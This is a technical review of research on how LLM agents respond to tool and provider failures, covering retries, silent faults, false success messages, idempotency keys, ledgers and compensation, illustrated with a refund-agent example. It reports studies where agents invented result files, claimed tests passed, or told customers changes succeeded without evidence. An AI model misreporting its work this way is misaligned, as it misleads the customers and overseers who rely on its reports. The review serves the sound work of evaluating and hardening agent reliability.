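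| Llama-3.1-8B, fixable | 98% | 93% | 92% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, unrecoverable | 2% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

With the normal tool reply, Qwen3-8B never repeated a call after a temporary error and always stopped after an unrecoverable one. Llama-3.1-8B did nearly the opposite. Llama would score 98% and Qwen 0% on a test with only temporary errors, and the ranking would reverse on a test with only unrecoverable errors. Neither model adapted its behavior to the type of error, and a fault profile needs both types to show this.

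When they received the normal reply, the other four models repeated the call after a temporary error in 12% to 37% of cases. Larger models did only slightly better. Qwen3-32B repeated the call in 32% of cases, and adding a note with advice raised this to 100%. Woo and colleagues point out that, because the advice names the correct action, these results measure whether a model follows advice, not whether it can diagnose an error.

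The instruction "Do not call any tool again" did not stop Llama in any of 60 cases, but a new user message after the failed call made it stop in 59 of 60. Woo and colleagues therefore kept the failed call in the conversation and put the note in a new user message. On unrecoverable errors, the larger Llama-3.3-70B stopped in 95% of cases with the normal reply, in 2% when the researchers deleted the failed call, and in 100% with the new arrangement. For models outside the Llama family, keeping the failed call made almost no difference on average.

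The researchers then built the new arrangement into the software that runs the model, where it has to recognise errors by itself. On explicit errors in ToolMaze, another benchmark, it raised the pass rate by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 for larger ones. It made no measurable difference on the tasks from *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, which are scored on the final state after many steps. One correct decision after an error may not change that state.

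In a small trial of a coding agent, two models each attempted six tasks in which a data service always refused access. With the new arrangement, the agent made one request and reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without it, the agent carried on and wrote a file of invented results in five of 12 runs. A keyword search counted seven of these 12 runs as truthful reports, but the researchers read the messages and found that one claimed the tests had passed and another only listed possible causes. Two more reported the error but left an invented file behind. An oracle that searches for words such as "access denied" would have missed all four problems.

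The arrangement could be dangerous for the refund agent because it classifies most timeouts as temporary and advises the model to repeat the call. If the payment company has paid the 40 dollars and the reply got lost, following that advice leads to a second payment. Woo and colleagues warn about this and say that such advice should be limited to reads and to writes that are safe to repeat. They tested only open-weight models of up to 70 billion parameters, so larger commercial models may respond differently. Still, a tester should make the injected error match the real one in its wording and its place in the conversation, because a change in either can alter the result.

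### Errors from the model provider

An agent's calls to the company that hosts its model can also fail. AgentChaos, a tool by Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), simulates these failures by changing the replies before they reach the scaffold. Its project page lists 65 fault settings, which the developers tested on five agent systems and four models.

If the model provider returns an error, the scaffold has to handle it because the model has returned no text. Retrying is usually safe, since asking a model for its next step doesn't move any money and the scaffold hasn't yet acted on the reply. The second reply may differ from the lost one, but the retry only takes more time and adds a fee.

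A reply that arrives incomplete is harder to handle. Suppose the refund agent's model writes "I'll refund the 40 dollars now" followed by a tool call, but only the sentence arrives. The scaffold finds no tool call, treats the text as the final message and ends the run. The customer reads that a refund is coming, but the agent hasn't issued one.

This may be why AgentChaos found that the most severe faults were not the most harmful. Truncated and empty replies spread through the systems without raising an error, and attempts to diagnose truncation were right only 4.3% of the time. All the systems got worse under faults, with pass@1 falling by up to 50 percentage points. AgentChaos also reports that the systems ranked in the same order whichever model they used. That makes sense for faults that the scaffold has to catch, for example by checking that a reply is complete before acting on it.

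## Wrong answers that look like successes

A tool can also fail silently, giving the agent no error message to react to. The order database might return the wrong price, or confirm an update it never saved.

### Four kinds of silent fault

| Fault | Example | Does a schema check catch it? | A check that can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed or truncated data that the scaffold can still read | get_order leaves out the last entry in the payment history, a 40-dollar refund from this morning | Only if a required field is missing or has the wrong type | Compare the number of entries with the stated total |
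| Stale data | get_order returns yesterday's copy of the record, from before that refund | No | Compare the time of the copy with the current time |
| Plausible wrong value | get_order gives the kettle's price as 45 dollars instead of 40 | No | Add up the prices and compare the sum with the 46 dollars the customer paid |
| False success message | update_order replies "Order updated", but the record hasn't changed | No | Read the order again |

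A schema check tests whether a reply has the expected fields, the right type of value in each and sometimes values within an allowed range. It would reject a price of "kettle" or −40 dollars, but it would accept 45 dollars when the correct price is 40. *SSCBench* injects wrong values and false success messages into τ-bench tasks. Its schema check, one of its automatic detectors, flagged none of 120 runs with faults.

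The truncated and stale replies in the table omit an earlier refund, so the agent may pay the customer a second time. The wrong price costs the shop 5 dollars. The false success message leaves the order open, and a clerk who finds it tomorrow may refund it again.

Agents can also falsely claim success when no tool has misled them. The customer reads the same false statement either way, so the tester needs the log of tool replies to find out whether the tool or the agent was wrong.

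### Silent faults in real services

Silent faults are easy to find in public services. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) audited part of ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific databases and programs for agents. They used a language model to compare each resource's documentation with its software and suggest likely failures. An agent then ran queries designed to trigger those failures, and two of the researchers checked 198 test cases from 15 resources by hand.

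Of the 91 confirmed silent failures, 52 came from the resource's API, the interface through which programs query it, and 25 from the wrapper, the code that connects the API to the agent. The most common problem, with 38 cases, was missing data or fields. For example, a search of EMDB, a database of molecular structures, returns at most 1,000 of its more than 61,000 records. The agent generally told the user when access was refused or a service was unavailable, but often didn't mention that a result might be incomplete.

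The researchers tested cases in which they already suspected a problem, so the 91 failures out of 198 don't mean that 46% of ordinary queries fail. Singh and colleagues give the same warning. Their definition is also broad enough to cover functions that a website offers but its API lacks, and an agent that can't run an analysis hasn't necessarily received a wrong answer.

Many of these faults are built into the software and affect every run. An agent that searches EMDB ten times gets the same incomplete list each time, so repeated runs would show perfect consistency. Testers would catch the mistake only by comparing the agent's answer with the correct number from another source.

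In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent slightly wrong queries to 15 public research APIs. Ten of them ignored at least one misnamed filter and returned the count for the whole collection, with a success code and no warning. One count was 691 times too large. Six of the 14 APIs that the researchers could test for page limits returned fewer records than requested, also without warning. In all, 11 of the 15 had at least one silent fault. The researchers chose mistakes that a user could plausibly make but didn't measure how often agents make them.

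### ToolMaze

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, compared silent faults with reported errors on the same tasks. Their benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools for work such as booking travel, checking prices and sending email. Each task has a graph that shows which tool calls depend on the results of others and where the agent can choose a different route. There are 100 tasks at each of four levels:

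- C1 tasks have a single chain of five to seven calls, with no substitute for a broken tool.
- C2 tasks have a step that the agent can do with another tool or a short series of tools.
- C3 tasks have a sequence of tools that a different sequence can replace.
- C4 tasks combine several such choices and take 11 calls on average.

The researchers ran each task without a fault and with each of four kinds of fault: reported and transient, reported and permanent, silent and transient, and silent and permanent. They chose in advance which step would fail. If the agent could do that step with several tools, the fault affected whichever it used first, so the agent couldn't avoid the fault by starting with a different tool.

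The recovery rate is the share of runs with a fault in which the agent responded correctly. After a transient fault, it could repeat the call. After a permanent one, it had to use a substitute, or stop if there was none. These are the averages for nine models, with a prompt that warned them about tool failures:

| Persistence | Reported error | Silent fault | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transient | 81.4% | 27.7% | 53.8 points |
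| Permanent | 38.1% | 17.6% | 20.5 points |

The paper's headline figure, a 37.15% fall in recovery, is the average of the two differences and is measured in percentage points. Recovery fell from about 60% to 23%, a relative drop of 62%. The gap is smaller for permanent faults because agents often failed to recover from them even when the tool reported them, which left less room for a further drop.

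Zhu and colleagues required that each silent fault in ToolMaze be detectable by common sense or basic logic, without looking anything up. Their examples include a price of −50 dollars, the weather in Tokyo for a question about Beijing, and a total of ten items above a list of two. An ordinary stale record or a wrong but plausible price, such as 45 dollars for a kettle, would not qualify. The low recovery rates therefore show that agents often accept obviously wrong results, but they don't measure how agents handle errors that look reasonable.

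The prompt also made a large difference for some models. Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered from 8% of silent transient faults with the standard prompt and 55% with a warning to consider whether returned data was coherent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 5% to 30%, while MiniMax-M2.7 stayed at about 10%. Both prompts instructed agents to take every fact from a tool and never to replace a tool's result with their own knowledge. This is a sensible rule against invented answers, but it may have discouraged agents from doubting what a tool returned.

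Zhu and colleagues also report that fault tolerance improves 3.66 times more slowly with model size than task success. They fitted straight lines to the results of six open-weight models, with size on a logarithmic scale. For every tenfold increase in size, success on tasks without faults rose by 17.85 points and recovery from faults rose by 4.88 points. The recovery figure combines reported and silent faults.

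Six models are too few to support such a precise ratio, and their sizes may not explain the trend. The larger Qwen3.5 model has about 11 times as many parameters as the smaller one (397 billion and 35 billion). Without faults, the larger model completed 42.0% of tasks and the smaller one 41.5% in one set of runs, and 44.5% and 38.0% in another. The average gain is 3.5 percentage points, far below the 17.85 that the fitted line predicts for a tenfold increase. Much of the slope probably comes from differences between model families, including how their developers trained them.

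### Plausible data

Truncated data can mislead an agent even when it contains nothing absurd. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* compares truncated data with other faults in 2,100 runs by four agents. Truncated data led to a confident wrong answer in 38.3% of runs, compared with 15.3% when the system refused access to a file. After a refusal, agents usually admitted that they couldn't get the information. In one example, an agent received half of the rows and reported their sum, $32,000, as the total revenue. The correct total was $48,750.

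The 38.3% figure probably underestimates the effect of missing data. In 84 of the 307 runs where the fault occurred, it changed nothing, for instance because the reply already had only one row.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) also finds that the rate of invented answers depends almost entirely on whether the tool's reply signals the failure. Adding one sentence to the prompt that gave agents a way to report failure cut dishonest answers about tenfold. Such a sentence can help an agent that has no value to report, but it is less useful when the agent has a value that looks right. When Dip and colleagues told agents in the prompt to be cautious and allowed them to say that a count could not be determined, 73.3% of answers under silent faults were still wrong, compared with 74.0% without those instructions.

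*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* classifies the 32,000-dollar answer as a fabrication. But an agent that correctly adds up every row it received hasn't invented anything. If nothing available to the agent indicated that rows were missing, the fault lies with the tool. If the tool's reply also included the total number of rows, the agent should have detected the gap.

### When a false belief is the agent's fault

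*SSCBench* turns this distinction into a rule for interpreting tests. Suppose a tester wants to claim that an agent relied on a false reply despite evidence against it. The claim needs three premises:

1. Contrary evidence exists, and the agent can get it with its normal tools before it has to use the false fact.
2. The evidence is sufficient to show that the fact is false.
3. In the run in question, the evidence reached the agent before it first used the fact.

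A run that lacks any of these may still show that a false reply spread into the agent's work, but it can't show that the agent ignored evidence.

Suppose update_order returns "Order updated" but leaves order 1001 unchanged. The agent can call get_order and see the old status, so the first premise holds. SSCBench requires the researchers to demonstrate this for each case with an actual sequence of permitted calls, so it isn't enough for the correct value to exist somewhere in the database.

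The second premise requires evidence from a source at least as authoritative as the false reply. The evidence must concern the same order and update, and the injected fault must not have altered it. The agent must also know enough to recognise the contradiction. A reading of order 1001 from before the update doesn't show that the reply is false, because the update was supposed to change the status. A current catalogue price of 45 dollars doesn't refute an order price of 40 dollars, since shops change their prices.

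The third premise is about timing. T_E is the step at which sufficient evidence has reached the agent, and T_S is the step at which the agent first uses the disputed fact in a message or a tool call. A call that only checks the fact doesn't count as a use. The evidence is early if T_E < T_S, late if T_E > T_S, and absent if it never arrives. If the refund agent tells the customer that the order is closed and only then reads the record, the evidence is late.

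When the evidence appears depends on the agent's later calls, so it can change from run to run. The researchers ran 89 combinations of model and case more than once, and in 11 of them the evidence changed between early, late and absent.

### Four faults and 1,191 runs

SSCBench used 120 cases from the shop and airline tasks of τ-bench, 30 for each of four faults. It tested two DeepSeek models (Flash and V4 Pro), GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model faced faults only in tasks it had first solved without them. This produced 1,191 runs with faults. The main results use only each model's first run of each case, so that models with repeated runs don't count more heavily.

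For two of the faults, the reply containing the fault also contained evidence that it was wrong. One fault moved a booking's return flight to a date before the outbound flight, and the agents accepted it in all 149 runs. The other changed the payment type but not the payment's identifier, and the agents accepted it in 89 of 150 runs. These results are good support for the claim that the agents ignored evidence, especially in the flight case, where an agent only had to compare two dates in the reply.

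A third fault changed an ordered item's variant to a different one. To detect this, the agent had to compare the item with the shop's product record. Agents accepted the wrong variant in 15 of 25 runs with early evidence and 32 of 33 with late evidence.

The fourth fault suppressed a change to an airline booking but still returned a success message. Agents accepted the false success in 101 of 141 runs, or 72%. The result looks different once the runs are sorted by when the agent saw the unchanged booking:

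| Unchanged booking seen | Runs | False success accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent first relied on the message | 57 | 17 |
| Only afterwards | 27 | 27 |
| Never | 57 | 57 |

So only 17 of the 101 runs support the claim that the agent accepted a false success despite seeing contrary evidence. Among runs with early evidence, the acceptance rate was 30%, not 72%. The 100% rates in the other two rows are unsurprising, since an agent with no contrary evidence has little reason to question a success message. The researchers call the comparison descriptive because agents that check early may differ in other ways from agents that don't.

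The models also differed widely, which the average does not show. GPT-5.6 Luna read the booking first in all 29 of its runs and accepted the false success message in one. DeepSeek V4 Pro never read the booking and accepted the message in all 30. GPT-5.6 Terra accepted it in all 25 of its runs, but in 20 of them it read the booking after telling the customer that the change had gone through. DeepSeek Flash read the booking first in 25 of 30 runs. By subtraction, it accounts for 13 or 14 of the 17 runs in which an agent saw the unchanged booking and still accepted the message.

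DeepSeek V4 Pro needs to start checking, Terra needs to check sooner, and DeepSeek Flash needs to act on what it finds. V4 Pro and Terra would both score 100% on overall acceptance rate, even though they need different fixes.

Late checks helped agents correct themselves. In 26 of the 27 runs with late evidence, the agent ended the run no longer endorsing the false success. But a customer who read that their flight was changed may have already left the conversation, and correcting the statement doesn't change the flight.

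In a further experiment, the researchers removed a cue that prompted agents to reread the booking. Across 115 matched pairs of runs, agents reread it in 61 runs with the cue and 18 without it, and in none of those 18 did they reread it before relying on the message. Acceptance rose from 76 runs to all 115. The models and the fault were the same, so the acceptance rate depended partly on the interface. A vendor could improve an agent's score on such a test by adding a reminder to the tool, but the improvement would disappear wherever the tools lack it.

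### Should the agent have checked?

One objection to SSCBench's argument is that it is too lenient on careless agents. DeepSeek V4 Pro could have read the booking in every run. An agent that moves money or changes a customer's travel plans arguably has a duty to look for evidence, and failing to look shouldn't excuse it.

The objection is right about the duty to check, but it supports a charge of failing to seek evidence, not of ignoring it. SSCBench's cases can show both faults. The researchers had established that an early check was possible in every case, so the 84 runs with late or absent evidence are good evidence that agents didn't check in time, though they don't show how agents treat evidence they have.

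Whether an agent was wrong not to check depends on its instructions and on what its tools' descriptions guarantee. In SSCBench, the tool's description stated that a success message meant the change was saved. Ordinary programs routinely rely on such guarantees, and software that checked every one would be slow. It would be fair to penalise the refund agent for skipping a check that its instructions require. If the instructions don't mention the check, the shop should decide whether it is worth doing before blaming the agent.

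Checking a write by reading it back takes at least one extra call. The refund task normally takes four calls, so checking both the refund and the order update would raise the total to six, or 50% more. Each extra call also adds waiting time and, if the model makes it, another model step. Suppose a read-back costs 1 cent and an undetected false success costs the shop 40 dollars. If the check always works, it pays for itself when more than one write in 4,000 is a false success, because 0.01 / 40 = 1 / 4,000. The check is probably not worthwhile for a low-stakes write, such as changing the font in a newsletter.

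Nobody seems to know how often real services return false success messages. Only four of the 91 failures that Singh and colleagues confirmed involved error handling or false success, but their sample can't be used to estimate a rate. A shop can estimate its own rate by comparing past success messages with its records.

A read-back can also raise false alarms. Many services keep several copies of a database, and a copy may be a few seconds out of date, so a refund that went through may seem missing. Suppose one refund in 10,000 is a false success and 1% of read-backs reach an outdated copy. Among 10,000 refunds, the agent would see about 100 false alarms and one real problem. If it paid again each time, it would make about 100 double payments to fix one missing refund. It should wait and read again before repeating a payment. The agent can be less careful when setting an order's status to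 "refunded", because doing that twice does no harm.

### Checks that the scaffold enforces

In 17 runs, agents saw the unchanged booking and still accepted the message, which suggests that a check is not enough if the agent can ignore the result. Dip and colleagues tested this with wrong counts. Their agents had to say how many of 400 catalogue records met two or three conditions, but the catalogue service silently misapplied the filters and returned only a number, so the agents couldn't inspect the records.

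The researchers' program, SilentGuard, checks such a number with two more queries. Suppose a shop has sold 100 kettles and customers have returned 12. The number returned plus the number not returned should equal the total, and 12 + 88 = 100. If the service ignores the condition about returns, it gives 100 for both groups, which add up to 200 instead of 100. The program then detects an error without needing the right answer. It would miss a fault that happened to keep the sum correct.

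Across seven open-weight models, 74.0% of answers under these faults were wrong when the agents had no protection. The researchers then tried different ways of using the check:

| Use of the check | Wrong answers | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the agent | 70.1% | 19% to 87% |
| Warn it and allow "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 0% to 59% |
| Withhold the number | 1.7% | 0% to 4% |

The agents had noticed the warnings, since their stated confidence fell and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. They apparently treated giving a number as mandatory, which explains why permission to decline helped so much. Even with that permission, one model gave a wrong answer in 59% of runs, so withholding the number was the only method that worked for all of them. Accuracy on tasks without faults did not fall.

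Withholding the number prevented wrong answers mainly by leaving questions unanswered. No answer is usually better than a wrong count, but a customer still needs a refund. Dip and colleagues list reading back a write as a suitable check, but they tested SilentGuard only on reads. A scaffold could call get_order after every update and block the message to the customer until the status is correct. The shop then wouldn't have to rely on the model to run the check or act on the result.

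### Finding the first error automatically

Sorting runs by when the evidence arrived requires someone to find the step at which the agent first relied on the false fact. People can do this reliably. Three reviewers of SSCBench trajectories chose the same step in 84 of the 86 cases where all three found one. But reading thousands of trajectories takes a lot of work, so the researchers tested whether software could replace the reviewers.

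The researchers used 88 runs in which an agent had accepted a false fact. A language model that saw the record of the run, the tool descriptions and the shop's or airline's rules found the exact step in 34% of them. When the researchers also told it what the fault was and what would refute it, it found the step in 49%. AgentRx, a tool for diagnosing failed agent runs, reached 51% with similar information. A refusal to answer counted as a miss.

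The judges also mistook the presence of a fault for the agent's acceptance of it. When given the extra information, the language model gave a verdict on 20 runs in which the agent had not accepted the fault, and wrongly reported acceptance in 16 of them. A tester who used these verdicts would blame agents that had handled the false reply correctly.

AgentRx detected 93% of acceptances when the evidence came early and 90% when it came late, but only 9% when it never came. This is probably because a judge reading the trajectory sees the same convincing success message as the agent, with nothing to contradict it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports a similar weakness on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps. The best language model judge scored 0.54 at separating false claims of completion from true ones, where guessing would score 0.5.

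When a write is suppressed, an oracle that reads the database can detect the missing change without a judge. This check doesn't show whether the agent had seen evidence of the problem before it told the customer that the change had been made, so people still need to review at least a sample of the trajectories.

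## Writes whose outcome the agent cannot see

When the reply to a write gets lost, the agent sees only a timeout, whereas a false success message at least gives it a claim to check. After a timeout in the refund example, the agent has to decide what to do next without knowing whether the customer has the 40 dollars.

### Three choices after a timeout

| Agent's next step | If the company never paid | If it paid and the reply got lost |
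|---|---|---|
| Retry | The customer has 40 dollars, as intended | The customer has 80 dollars |
| Assume success | The order says "refunded", but the customer has nothing | Correct |
| Stop and leave the order open | The customer has nothing until someone takes up the case | The customer has 40 dollars, but the order looks unpaid and a clerk may pay again |

Each choice leads to a wrong or unfinished result in at least one column. Knowing how often the payment went through helps only a little. If the company has paid in 70% of such timeouts, an agent that always retries pays twice in those cases, and an agent that always assumes success leaves the customer unpaid in the other 30%.

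Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, defines the possible bad outcomes by comparing the oracle's list of effects in the external system with the runtime's ledger. The runtime is the software that runs the agent's tool calls, and it records in the ledger what it has started and finished.

- A duplicate effect is more than one effect for the same intended action, such as two refunds for one kettle.
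- A lost effect is missing from the external system although the runtime reports the action as complete.
- An orphaned effect exists in the external system, but the ledger has no final entry for it.
- An outcome is ambiguous if the runtime can't determine whether the effect took place.

Some duplicates do no harm. For example, Xu's oracle counts a duplicate when the agent sets a status to the same value twice. Li also counts a double charge that the agent later reverses, because the customer was still charged twice. Duplicate rates in these studies can therefore exceed the rate of lasting damage.

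### An identifier for each action

The standard remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that marks repeated requests as the same action:

1. Before the first call, the scaffold creates a key, say "refund-1001-A".
2. It sends the key with the refund request.
3. The payment company looks the key up. If the key is new, the company pays 40 dollars and stores the key with the result. If it already has the key, it returns the stored result and pays nothing.
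4. After a timeout, the scaffold sends the same request with the same key.

A retry is now correct in both columns of the table.

This works only if the receiving system honours the key and stores the key and the effect in a single step. If the company paid first and crashed before storing the key, the retry would pay again. If it stored the key as completed and crashed before paying, the retry would get a success message for a refund that never happened. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) finds a related flaw in a draft protocol, in which the service adds a charge to the customer's total before it replies. If the reply is lost and the client retries without a stable key, the service can count the charge twice. The paper proposes saving the key, the cost and the result together.

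A request can also lack a key because the interface doesn't require one. The same analysis covers ACP, a checkout protocol whose ordinary web interface requires a key for every change. In its MCP version the key is optional, so an agent can send a valid checkout request without it.

Keys also expire. The simulated tools in Liu and colleagues' study are guaranteed to keep a key for 24 hours. If a shop's payment company offered the same guarantee, an agent that returned to a failed refund two days later could not rely on the old key.

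### Retries with a new identifier

An ordinary program can repeat a stored request exactly, but a language model may write a new one. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) had an agent make a bank transfer and then restored the agent to a point before the transfer. The agent wrote the request again with a new reference number, and the simulated bank paid twice in all 10 trials. In 10 trials without the restore, it never paid twice. The test was small and used one model, but it shows how a repeated transfer can get past a bank that checks for duplicates.

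The scaffold can calculate the key instead of leaving it to the model, but the calculation may have the same weakness. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) compute the key as a short code from the agent's name, the type of action, the contents of the request and the current time period. If the model gives the reason for the refund as "kettle returned" and then, when it retries, as "customer sent back kettle", the key changes and the service treats the retry as a new refund. An identical retry also gets a new key if it falls in the next time period.

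Leaving out the wording and the time causes the opposite problem. Suppose an order contains two 40-dollar kettles and the customer returns them a week apart. A key made only from the order number and the amount would be the same for both refunds, so a service that still had the key on record would not pay the second. Each key should stand for one decision to pay a refund. The scaffold should create the key once for that decision, save it and attach it to every attempt to pay.

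Li's results show how important it is for a retry to reuse the original key. In one set of tests, every write that needed a key could take one, and timed-out requests took effect later. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate, but 68% of the 56 retries that followed a first attempt without a key did. In two cases the agent made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both retries caused duplicates.

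A model may also choose the wrong key when it sees more than one. Liu and colleagues told models which key was valid and asked what to do after a timeout. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the right key in all 40 decisions when no other was visible. When the prompt also listed an invalid "Candidate recovery key", it used the right key in only 10 decisions, used the invalid one in 11 and left the other 19 unresolved. When the invalid key was labelled "Alternative key string" instead, it chose correctly 39 times. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra made no mistakes with any label. The word "recovery" strongly encourages the error, and the researchers ran the models with reasoning turned off, so the result doesn't show how often this would happen in practice, but it is still a reason to have the scaffold attach the key.

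### Recording the intention and checking afterwards

A key that exists only in memory is lost if the scaffold crashes, so the scaffold should write a ledger entry such as "refund-1001-A, 40 dollars, in progress" before the call and mark it complete after the reply. If it writes the entry only after the call and crashes in between, it restarts with no record of a refund the customer may already have received.

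The entry identifies which action is in doubt but not whether it took effect. To find out, the scaffold queries the payment company about refund-1001-A, a step called reconciliation. If the company has paid, the scaffold marks the entry complete and continues with the order update. If the company confirms that the attempt ended without a payment, the scaffold can try again. If the company can't confirm either outcome, the entry stays open for a person to resolve.

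The answer "no refund found" is hard to interpret because the company may never have received the request, its search may be a few seconds out of date, or the request may still be waiting in a queue. Liu and colleagues therefore consider a retry justified only if a valid key protects it or reliable evidence shows that the first attempt has ended without an effect and can't take effect later. Without either, a retry does no harm if the company never received the request, but it creates a duplicate refund if the search was out of date or the request was still in the queue.

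Mansoor and colleagues tested a program that checks the external system before it allows a retry. In the setting with the most faults, 20% of runs with the program produced duplicates on each of the two tasks, compared with 72% and 76% for an ordinary agent. This comparison exaggerates the program's benefit, because the researchers instructed the ordinary agent to retry without checking and to leave out keys. The remaining duplicates are surprising, since the program sends a key with every attempt. Either the simulated service didn't always honour the keys or the keys changed, and the researchers don't explain which. The study covers only one model and these two tasks, with 25 runs in each setting.

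### Requests that are still on their way

Li proves that checking alone can't always prevent duplicates. Suppose the refund service takes no keys and a request times out. The request may have been lost, or it may go through after a delay. In both cases, every lookup returns "no refund found" until the delayed refund becomes visible. An agent that always completes the task when the request is lost must retry at some point, say within ten minutes. If a delayed request takes longer than that, the agent has seen the same evidence, so it retries then too and the customer gets two refunds, 80 dollars in total. Preventing this requires either a known limit on the delay or an agent that sometimes gives up or asks for help.

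Li tested this with nine recent models on simulated billing, email, ticketing and other services, in 25,930 runs. When the write had taken effect and only the reply was lost, six frontier models caused duplicates in 0.5% of runs, because they usually checked for the write before retrying. When the write took effect 90 seconds later, the same models caused duplicates in 56% of runs, because they checked too early, found nothing and sent the request again.

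Waiting longer before the check helps if the delay is short. The table gives the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once, for four of the models:

| Method | Delay of 90 seconds | Delay between 40 seconds and 2 hours | Average simulated time with the variable delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent decides for itself | 39% | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 99% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
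| Wait 1 hour, then check | Not tested | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Keys on every write, attached by software | 93% | 94% | 1.5 minutes |

Keys did not reach 100% because agents sometimes changed a key or sent the first attempt without one. The exact figures for the variable delay depend on the range Li chose, but any fixed wait fails when the delay is longer than the wait.

An unreliable lookup may be worse than none. Frontier models duplicated 28% to 31% of keyless writes that they could look up, but only 13% of those they couldn't. Without a lookup, they referred the problem to a simulated operator in 87% of runs. The comparison is limited because only one service lacked a lookup, and the simulated operator knew the true state of every failed write, which a real operator might not. These results don't justify removing a shop's lookup, but the lookup should distinguish "not paid" from "not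 paid yet".

### Undoing an action

Sometimes the outcome is clear but unwanted. A compensation is a later action that reverses an earlier one, such as cancelling a flight after the hotel booking for the same trip failed. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi et al., 2026) describes software that carries out compensations without relying on the model to plan them. The software records every tool call. After a lasting failure, it looks for another way to do the step, and if it finds none, it undoes the completed actions in reverse order.

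To do this, it needs a record of which tool undoes which, and which details to pass on, such as the booking reference. It gets this from the MCP tool definitions, then from the developer's settings, and as a last resort from a language model. Perera and colleagues argue that developers can't write recovery code for every path an agent might take, and that language models make mistakes when they try to recover from complicated failures. They report that, on complex problems, their method was at least 1.5 times better in both time and tokens than recovery planned by a language model.

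No software can make compensation work for every action. The agent can't unsend an email, the customer may have spent the money, and the call that reverses an action can also time out. Perera and colleagues add another risk by assuming that a tool has no side effects if they can't find a tool that reverses it. They would treat the refund agent's send_message tool as having no side effects. They acknowledge that the assumption needs more work.

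Undoing an action before finding out whether it happened is also dangerous. If the agent responds to the timeout by charging the customer's card 40 dollars to reverse the refund, and the refund never went through, the customer is 40 dollars worse off. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) calls this an orphaned compensation. This differs from Xu's orphaned effect, which is a real effect that the ledger doesn't record as finished.

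### Removing one safeguard at a time

Xu built a runtime that combines permission checks, a ledger, idempotency keys and reconciliation. It also saves a sealed record of each call as evidence. He compared it with three simpler versions, and with versions that lacked one safeguard or a group of related ones. The external system was a small database that could add an alert, create or update a ticket, and change a case's state. The oracle recorded effects there separately from the runtime's ledger.

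There were ten classes of fault:

| Point of the fault | Faults |
|---|---|
| Before the effect | Invalid permission; crash after the runtime records its intention; crash during the call |
| After the effect | Lost or late reply; crash before the ledger records completion; failure to save the evidence; failure to save the final ledger entry |
| Other | Pause or forced stop; repeated delivery of a request; altered evidence |

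Xu wrote 24 cases and had two models respond to each one twice, for 96 responses. He replayed the responses in 7,513 trials on Windows and 7,513 on Linux. On each system, 4,000 trials had no fault.

The main results were the same on both systems. The totals differ because the comparisons covered different sets of faults:

| Version | Duplicate effects | Orphaned effects | Ambiguous outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
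| Full runtime | 0 of 200 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| No reconciliation | 0 of 200 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| No ledger | 0 of 300 | 170 of 170 | 0 of 100 |
| Each of the three simpler versions | 117 of 200 | 100 of 100 | 34 of 100 |

The version without reconciliation never repeated an effect. But whenever it crashed after an effect, it couldn't determine whether the effect had happened. With the refund agent, the customer would get exactly 40 dollars, but the order would stay open until someone investigated. Xu concludes that preventing duplicates and recovering from a crash are separate properties.

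The result partly depends on how the runtime treats an unfinished action. When the runtime receives the same request again, it reports the outcome as ambiguous and doesn't resend the request. Resending would have been safe if the external system honours the idempotency key. Li proves that repeating a request with the same key until a reply arrives produces exactly one effect, if the service returns the original result for repeats. Idempotency can therefore allow recovery if the runtime resends the request. Reconciliation is essential when the key has expired, the service doesn't accept keys, or the runtime isn't allowed to resend.

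The recovery rate is better evidence for the ledger than the 170 orphaned effects. An effect is orphaned if the ledger has no final entry for it, so a version without a ledger is almost certain to orphan every effect. The full runtime recovered correctly in all 300 trials of this comparison, and the version without a ledger did so in 200.

The rate of duplicates also depends on the mixture of operations, so 117 out of 200 isn't a natural rate. In a later set of trials with lost or late replies, each simpler version duplicated every alert and every ticket update, 66 of 100 trials in all. None duplicated a change to a case, because the database accepted the change only if the case was still in its earlier state. The refund agent's shop could protect update_order in the same way, by accepting "refunded" only for an order whose current status is "return received".

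### Costs and limits of the full runtime

The full runtime handled about one-seventh as many operations per second as the simplest version. On Linux the rate fell from 319 to 42, and on Windows from 21 to 3. Each action also needed about 10 kilobytes of extra storage. A shop with 1,000 refunds a day and three writes per refund would hardly notice, because even at 3 operations per second it could process all 3,000 writes in under 17 minutes. The overhead matters more for a system that handles thousands of writes a minute.

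The runtime also marked an action complete only after saving the evidence. When Xu made the save fail, 75 of 100 trials on each system ended unresolved. The runtime saves this evidence after the call, so a full disk could leave a customer refunded but the order still open. Stopping there is reasonable if the shop needs a complete record of every payment. A shop that cares more about prompt service might let the agent finish and repair the record later. The shop should choose between these policies before the fault occurs.

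The study's thousands of trials reuse only 24 cases, and software tends to give the same result each time it runs the same case. The 100 lost-reply trials, for example, used only 12 cases. If each case counts as one observation, finding no duplicates in 12 observations shows with 95% confidence only that the duplicate rate is below 22%. Xu similarly warns against treating the trials as hundreds of independent cases. He adds that matching results on Windows and Linux show that one program behaves consistently, but are not an independent replication.

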